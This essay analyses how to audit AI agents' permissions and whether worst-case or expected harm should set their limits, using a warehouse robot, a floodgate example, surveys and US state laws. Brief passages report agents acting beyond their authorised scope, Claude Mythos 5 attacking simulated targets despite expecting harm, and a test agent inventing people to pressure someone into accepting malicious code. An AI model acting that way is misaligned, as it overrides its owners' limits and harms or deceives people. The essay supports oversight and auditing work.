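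The auditor starts with the credentials. The owner's list has two actuators, the robot's drive motors and its lift. The credential system shows a third, because in March a technician gave the agent a key to the dock door for a trial and never withdrew it. With the truck lane closed and a barrier at the edge, the auditor uses the agent's account to send the robot to the dock, and the door opens. If the robot fell off the edge, it would land with

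600 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 1.2 m ≈ 7,000 joules

That could kill anyone below, so the claimed ceiling is wrong.

Next, the auditor rolls a foam dummy into the robot's path 60 times. The scanner detects it every time, which by the rule of three suggests that it misses less than 5 percent of the time. But the robot hits the dummy anyway. The brakes slow a full load by 1.5 metres per second every second, so from its top speed of 2 metres per second the robot needs

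2² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.3 metres

to stop. It reaches the dummy at 1 metre per second, with 300 joules of energy, about 20 times the FAA's limit for a drone over people.

The change records show why. The owner tested the brakes when the top speed was 1.5 metres per second and the loaded robot could stop in 0.75 metres. In June, a manager raised the top speed to shorten deliveries and recorded the decision properly, but nobody repeated the test.

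Finally, the auditor compares two logs for one week. The agent's log lists 412 trips, while the robot's wheel sensors recorded 415. The three extra trips were made under a supervisor's login that the agent could also use, so nobody can tell who ordered them.

The owner can fix most of this in an afternoon by withdrawing the door key, restoring the old speed limit and giving the agent its own login. The auditor should then repeat the tests. Examining the AI model would not have revealed any of these faults.

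### How permissions grow between audits

The door key and the higher speed limit are typical of how permissions grow. Someone widens a permission for a good reason, the work goes well, and nobody has a reason to narrow it again. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

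A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence, another security company, supports this. Of the IT and security leaders surveyed, 94 percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent limited agents to the access their work required. The rest used broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. According to TechInformed, the firm surveyed 202 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 65 percent reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. Cequence sells protection against this problem, so the wording of the questions may have influenced the answers, but the gap of 61 percentage points between confidence and practice is hard to attribute to wording alone.

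Small increases in a limit compound. If a company raises a robot's speed limit by 10 percent every quarter, the limit triples in three years and the robot's kinetic energy at that limit rises almost tenfold. An auditor who compares each limit only with last year's will never see a change of more than 46 percent. Auditors should therefore also compare each limit with the one in the original safety assessment.

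New permissions also combine with old ones. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 pairs. If it gains two a month, it has 34 permissions and 561 pairs after a year. Wang and colleagues projected that about 4 percent of the agent skill pairs they studied were dangerous. At that rate, the number of dangerous pairs would grow from about two to 22, even if someone had approved every new permission separately.

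If audits are yearly, an unsafe permission lasts six months on average before anyone finds it, by the same reasoning as for proof tests. An owner can shorten this by having ordinary software compare the issued credentials with the approved list every night. Permissions can also expire unless somebody renews them, so forgotten ones lapse. Audits should sometimes be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can withdraw unapproved credentials the day before and reissue them the day after.

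### What can outsiders see now?

Outsiders can see very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. It is based on public information up to 31 December 2025 and corrections from the developers, not on tests of the agents. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety. Of the 240 safety fields across all 30 agents, 135 had no public information.

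| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 |
| Chat agents with tools | 42 of 96 |

Staufer and colleagues found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they reviewed, and they found no information about outside testing for 23. There was no documented way to stop four agents that can act on their own. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

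A developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so missing information in the index doesn't prove that safeguards are absent. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments. Developers may also have published more since then. The index covers only general-purpose software, so it contains nothing about plant controllers or warehouse robots.

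Organisations that use agents also often have a limited view of what the agents do. Zorz reported in October on a survey in which 70 percent of organisations said that their AI now decides and does things that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Although 84 percent said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The respondents were 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio, which published the survey, sells software that restricts which systems can reach one another.

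The organisations in the 70 percent may still approve some of their agents' actions. The 49 percent figure reflects what respondents believe, and some would probably find gaps if an auditor asked them to reconstruct a particular day. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported a similar difficulty in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, based on research by Palo Alto Networks, also a security vendor.

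Lagonsin reports that 26 percent of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. For an auditor, this is the most worrying answer, because an agent with that power could widen its own permissions. Respondents seemed to understand the general problem, since 69 percent agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

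### Which laws require audits or incident reports?

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, meaning the most powerful AI models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
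| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Californian law also requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. The sources for the reporting deadlines are Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* and, for Illinois, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

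Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and assesses the developer's internal controls, but neither task requires visiting a customer's factory.

All three laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A chemical company that buys access to a model and connects it to a reactor has no duties under them. California's definition of catastrophic risk also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tanker fire that killed 20 people could fall below both thresholds.

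*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found that state AI laws in the United States impose duties to report, assess or disclose but do not give anyone the power to halt a system. Of 40 AI laws and other governance documents from several countries, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. Perez also had two language models classify more than 1,200 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, not the legal authority. The language models may have misjudged some incidents, but the result suggests that inspectors should test whether a system can be stopped as well as read the policy.

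### Who inspects the operators?

In the United States, the inspectors who already visit dangerous equipment depend on what it is.

| Equipment | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or a state equivalent |
| Large chemical plants | OSHA and the EPA |
| Trucks | FMCSA and state police, plus California's DMV for driverless trucks there |
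| Delivery drones | The FAA |
| Laboratories with the most dangerous microbes | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture |
| Stockbrokers' trading systems | The SEC |

OSHA's process safety rule, which covers plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, already requires much of what an AI auditor would want. Companies must inspect and test their interlocks, follow a written procedure for changes to equipment or technology, and audit their own compliance at least every three years.

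The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a pump for another that meets the same specification. OSHA wrote this in 1992, without AI agents in mind. No specification describes a model's behaviour closely enough to show that two versions are equivalent, so a careful plant would treat every new version as a change, even though a company might argue that the exemption covers new versions of the same model.

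Existing inspectors have two main weaknesses. OSHA is responsible for millions of workplaces but inspects only tens of thousands a year, so most warehouses will not see an inspector for a long time. Inspectors who can spot a corroded relief valve also may not know how to list an AI agent's credentials. The quickest remedy may be to add a software specialist to existing inspections, since a new AI agency would first have to learn about industrial equipment.

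### Independence and trade secrets

Auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A common fund paid these auditors, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

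The Illinois law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, but the developer still hires the auditor. States could go further by assigning auditors, as in Gujarat. In another model, used for boilers in many states, insurance companies employ the inspectors and lose money if a boiler that passed inspection explodes.

Companies also want to keep the results confidential. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that Illinois developers may redact audit reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the original for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the state receives the redacted version and has no explicit right under the law to see the original. A developer could therefore redact the most important finding,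 and the state might have no easy way to know.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to auditing equipment than to auditing a model. An auditor can test the warehouse robot's brakes without seeing the model's code or training data. Publishing the robot's top speed, stopping distance and test date would reveal little to a competitor. A full list of the agent's credentials would help an attacker, so only the regulator should receive it.

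Checking the limits is harder when an agent deals with other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that failures can then emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, the warehouse's auditor may have no right to examine a customer's agent that sends orders to the warehouse. But the auditor can still send the warehouse a dangerous order in the customer's format and see whether the robot carries it out.

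## Is worst-case harm the right basis for permissions?

An auditor can confirm that a warehouse robot stays within its limits, but this doesn't show whether the worst accident it could cause is the right basis for them. The owner could instead base the robot's permissions on its expected harm, the model's capabilities, its judgment and record, or who will pay for the damage.

To compare these, take an invented example, an agent that would control a dam's floodgates at night. At present an operator on call drives in before a storm. About once in 500 years, on average, the operator arrives too late and a flood drowns 50 people in the town, which is 0.1 deaths a year. The agent would open the gates in time. But at worst it could open them all at once on a dry night and drown 200 people camping by the river. (If it kept them shut, a fixed overflow would protect the dam.)

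### Expected harm

Expected harm accounts for how often things go wrong, and a company can weigh it against the benefits. A severity-first rule ignores both frequency and benefits. It would allow an agent that wastes $300 of its $500 budget every week to save $200 of staff time, because the worst-case loss is small.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies, calculates an agent's expected yearly loss as

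L = N × q × (1 − d) × l

where N is the number of actions a year, q is the share that are unsafe, d is the share of unsafe actions that safeguards stop in advance, and l is the loss from each one that gets through. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year and one in 1,000 is unsafe. If safeguards stop 95 percent of those and each of the rest costs $200, the expected loss is $1,000.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) tested a gate that judges each action much as an insurer would and allows it only if it fits within a risk budget. The test simulated a customer-service desk that handles refunds, coupons and account changes.

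| Rule | Share of the agent's authority allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 75% | $287 |
| Gate, budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Gate, budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Gate, budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |

With a budget of 700, the gate allowed slightly more than the fixed cap did and roughly halved the loss. The simulation had only five scenarios, and its designers chose the losses, so it shows only what such a gate can do when somebody knows the risks. It also penalized the gate for refusing legitimate requests. Without that penalty, the gate would have blocked everything.

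The probability of harm also depends on how long the agent runs without review. Nagaraj and Lee therefore start from the chance of a harmful action at each step. If that chance is a constant h, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is one in 10,000, the risk is 1 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 10,000 steps. An owner who tests an agent only on short jobs will underestimate the risk of leaving it unattended overnight.

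### The model's capabilities

Several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The best argument for basing safeguards on capability is that some information is dangerous even if the model controls no physical equipment. This approach also lets a developer protect the public from all its customers at once, including those who would never list what their agents can reach.

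But capability tests can miss a lot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis that Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki published in October 2026, warns that evaluators may test components separately when the danger comes from combining them. A company may also add tools after the evaluation. And a high capability score doesn't rule out safe uses. The dam's owner could use the most capable model available to forecast floods and still have the operator move the gates.

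The consequences of a wrong decision are also harder to estimate for a model than for a dam, whose owner can at least count the campers and the townspeople. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that nobody can credibly identify the consequences of misclassifying a general-purpose AI model.

### The model's judgment and record

Hospitals give surgeons more freedom as they show good judgment, and companies could treat models the same way. Judgment matters because no list of permissions covers every situation. For example, an agent with permission to open a floodgate should still notice a canoeist below it.

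Anthropic asks Claude, in guidance reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), to weigh how likely an action is to cause harm, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would be its direct cause. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a test of whether an agent declines harmful actions that its permissions allow. Good judgment of this kind reduces harm wherever the ceiling on permissions is set.

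Showing that the judgment will hold is much harder. Claude Mythos 5 attacked simulated targets even when it said an attack would harm real people, and no practical amount of testing can prove that a rare failure won't happen. Owners' judgment of agents is also uneven. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey in which software practitioners' monitoring of agents depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on time and fatigue. An owner may therefore loosen supervision out of fatigue while believing that the agent has proved itself.

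### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the dam's owner would pay for any deaths the agent caused and could decide how much autonomy to allow. The owner knows the equipment better than a regulator does and has a reason to weigh the risks against the benefits. If the law also required insurance, victims would have a better chance of compensation, and insurers could charge more for badly designed systems.

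This works only if the owner expects to pay. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* gives a formula for when cheating is worthwhile. If cheating gains G when nobody catches it and costs a penalty C when somebody does, and honesty pays T, then a person who cares only about the average payoff cheats when the chance of getting caught is below

(G − T) / (G + C)

Suppose a company could save $100,000 by skipping safety tests. If it would have to pay $60 million for the resulting accident, a 0.2 percent chance of paying is enough to deter it. But if the company is worth only $1 million, it can lose no more than that, so the chance has to exceed 9 percent.

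Insurance fills only part of this gap. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for underwriting agents, calculates insured losses by subtracting deductibles, losses above the policy limit and a discount for doubt about whether the agent was responsible. A high-risk agent can therefore have low insured losses, and its premium may not reflect the danger. To check its scale of losses, the proposal uses 31 public events, including a $2.3 billion cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare. None was an insurance claim for an AI agent, and they don't show how often agents cause losses.

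Victims also have to know whom to sue. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell who is responsible for it.

### When the two rules disagree

Suppose a severity-first rule requires a person to approve every command if an agent could kill more than ten people. The floodgate agent could kill 200, so the operator stays in charge. An expected-harm rule would let the agent run the gates if it causes fewer deaths than it prevents. If p is its yearly chance of causing the worst accident, that means

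200p < 0.1, or p < 1 in 2,000

| Chance of the accident each year | Deaths caused per year | Deaths prevented per year | Expected-harm rule | Severity-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 | Allow | Require approval |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Allow | Require approval |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Require approval | Require approval |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.1 | Require approval | Require approval |

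The disagreement in the first two rows depends entirely on p. Suppose one expert believes the top row and another the bottom row. Keeping the operator causes about one extra death every ten years if the first expert is right, while trusting the agent causes about 19 if the second is right. Because the second mistake is so much worse, even an expected-harm rule supports keeping the operator if there is more than about a 5 percent chance that the second expert is right.

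Testing is unlikely to settle the argument. By the rule of three, showing that p is below 1 in 2,000 would take 6,000 years without an accident at one dam, or 80 years without one at 75 similar dams.

Changing the equipment is more practical. Suppose the owner fits gears that open the gates slowly, so the river rises gradually and most campers can walk away. The worst accident would kill two people. Slower gates also prevent fewer floods, so the agent would save 0.08 lives a year. The agent would be worth using if p is below 0.08 ÷ 2, or 1 in 25, and running it at 75 dams for a year could show that. The severity-first rule would also allow the agent, since two deaths is below the limit of ten.

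### Does severity-first ignore too much?

Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) made the best-known case against strong precaution, the idea that regulators should restrict an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Sunstein called the principle "literally paralyzing" because inaction carries risks too. In the dam example, leaving the operator in charge could drown 50 people in the town, so applying the ten-death limit to both options would forbid both.

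Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal partly to probability neglect, where people focus on a bad outcome and ignore how unlikely it is, and to loss aversion, which makes a new danger seem worse than missing out on an equal benefit. One remedy is to count missed benefits as harm. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, includes inaction and missed opportunities in its list of harms, and its successor, *AgentDoG2* (2026), still counts missed deadlines as harm.

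Sachs (2011) replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that strong precaution mainly shifts the burden of proof to the company that creates a risk. Drug makers already bear this burden when they seek Food and Drug Administration approval for a new medicine. A company could meet it by showing that the benefits outweigh the costs. The dam's owner could then earn an exception to the ten-death limit, but would still need evidence about p.

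A severity-first rule is also less restrictive than a ban. The agent can still forecast the flood and recommend when to open the gates, so the town loses only the benefit of letting it act without approval. But if the dam's operator lives an hour away, that may be most of the agent's benefit.

Sunstein is more sympathetic to worst-case thinking in a later paper, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He thinks maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, makes most sense when nobody can assign probabilities, one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, and choosing the safer option gives up little. It makes little sense for a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, when the odds of a real catastrophe are unknown and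 waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### Keeping a more dangerous human in charge

If the optimist is right about p, the severity-first rule keeps the more dangerous controller at the dam. A ban on driverless tankers might have the same effect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) points out that regulation, like technology, reduces risks but also creates new harms.

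The operator can open the same gates and drown the same campers, so a consistent rule needs a reason to trust a person more than the agent. One reason is that operators have run dams for generations, which gives some idea of how often they make terrible mistakes. Another is that a hundred operators are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night. These reasons justify asking for more evidence about the agent, but they don't prove that people are safer. The objection remains strong if the agent has no way to supply that evidence under the rule.

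One way is to run the agent without giving it control of the gates. For a few years it would record when it would have opened each gate, and engineers would compare its choices with the operator's. This would reveal common mistakes but rarely a one-in-2,000 failure. The agent might also behave differently once its commands take effect.

The owner should also compare the agent with simpler devices, not just with the present operator. A float switch that opens one gate at a set water level might prevent most of the late openings. If so, the agent's advantage over the switch is much smaller than 0.1 lives a year.

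### Any story can end in disaster

A severity-first rule has to exclude far-fetched stories, such as one in which a calendar assistant moves a meeting, a diplomat misses a warning and a war breaks out. The United States had a similar problem with environmental reviews. A 1978 regulation required federal agencies to include a worst-case analysis if they went ahead without important information about a project's effects. Yost defended the requirement as a rule for rare but important cases in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983).

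The Council on Environmental Quality dropped the requirement in 1986, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only those with credible scientific support. The U.S. Supreme Court later held that the underlying environmental law did not itself require a worst-case analysis.

A company could apply the same test to an agent by asking for evidence for every step between the actuator and the harm. The floodgate story passes because engineers can calculate how fast the river would rise. The calendar story fails because the step involving the diplomat lacks evidence. But the test may exclude harms that nobody has seen before. For example, before July 2026, many companies might have dismissed as conjecture a story in which a test agent invents several people to pressure a stranger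 into accepting malicious code.

Sunstein also notes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low. A severity-first rule therefore still requires some judgment of probability, but a much rougher one, such as whether an outcome is credible at all. The expected-harm rule requires enough precision to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

### Harm through advice and software

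The hardest objection to answer is that an AI system with no dangerous actuator can still cause serious harm. "Narrow permissions alone do not establish safety," according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because people and other software can turn a model's output into action. The paper also points out that a model can cause harm by doing exactly what a malicious user asks.

Suppose a coding agent writes the braking program for 10,000 warehouse robots. ExxonMobil's reviewers would count its code changes as reversible, which they are until the robots ship. After that, a mistake could injure people in hundreds of buildings before anyone updates the program. The agent's worst-case harm should therefore include any harm that machines running its code could do, unless an independent safeguard, such as a separate brake, would prevent it.

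*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes this approach in a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It defines unacceptable harm as any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, over the lifetime of every product made with the agent. To add up the risks, it assigns each accident to one main cause. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested this rule on accidents with mixed causes, such as a careless mistake that an attacker later exploits.

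Harm from advice is harder to limit. If 10 million people ask a chatbot about their medicines and one in 100,000 follows a dangerous answer, the chatbot harms 100 people. No valve or spending cap would prevent this. The owner could limit the chatbot to approved leaflets, but that would remove much of its value. For general advice, the model's accuracy and judgment matter more than its permissions, and for requests to help with weapons, its capabilities matter more. A severity-first rule can show that there is no credible limit on the harm such a system could cause, but it offers little help in making the system safer.

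### What the disagreement is really about

Much of the dispute is about how well anyone can know the probability of failure. Daniel Farber notes that cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities that analysts can quantify with reasonable confidence, and that leaving out a catastrophe because nobody can quantify it could seriously distort the result. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, supports maximin for AI on these grounds, but he also thinks experts can make rough estimates from precedents, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Someone who trusted such estimates to within a factor of ten would need a severity-first rule much less.

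*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that expected losses add up in the same way whether or not failures are independent, as long as each estimate already allows for the effect of one failure on another. If 100 dams use the same agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 200 people, the expected loss is two deaths a year whether or not the accidents are linked.

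| How the agents fail | Expected deaths per year | Chance of two or more accidents in a year | Most likely toll if that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2 | About 1 in 20,000 | 400 |
| All together | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |

An expected-harm rule treats the two rows as equal. People who think losing 20,000 lives at once is worse than losing 200 lives on each of a hundred occasions will also want a limit on severity. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have reflected this view, with the standard that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be a hundred times less likely.

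People also disagree about how much it matters who bears the harm. *Owner-Harm* (2026) treats damage to the person or company that deploys an agent as a separate category. An owner risking only its own money can reasonably accept a gamble that pays off on average. The campers, however, bear a new risk from an agent that protects the town, and nobody has asked them. Better data on p would not settle whether saving more townspeople justifies endangering the campers.

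### Severity as a gate, expected harm inside it

A company can use more than one basis. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* uses expected loss only as an extra check. A good result on that check cannot override a veto or replace a mandatory control, and recovering money afterwards never counts as stopping an unsafe action. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, chose to raise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum. He suggests a similar approach to precautions.

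For AI agents, the combined rule could work as follows:

1. Estimate the ceiling, including harm through software and advice. If it is above a set limit, or nobody can estimate it, a person approves each action.
2. Below the limit, compare the expected harm with the benefits, and withdraw agents that do more harm than good.
3. Let the owner seek an exception above the limit by showing that the benefits outweigh the harm even at the pessimistic end of the credible range.
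4. Use capability tests to decide what advice the model may give and when to retest the limits.
5. Require insurance for the harm that remains.

The model's good judgment would lower the expected harm in the second step but not the ceiling in the first. Airliners could qualify under the third step because of their long record. The floodgate agent would not qualify if its gates moved quickly, but if they moved slowly it would pass the first step and could begin a trial.

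*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that, where a person has to approve each action, authorisation should be stronger and have fewer shared weaknesses as the possible consequences grow. It adds that the design must allow for urgency and the harm that delay could cause. At the dam, that might mean a second operator at another site who can see the river through separate cameras and respond within minutes.

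Someone has to choose the limit of ten deaths, because no calculation can produce it. A dam owner who chose it alone would have a reason to set it high, because the campers would bear most of the risk.
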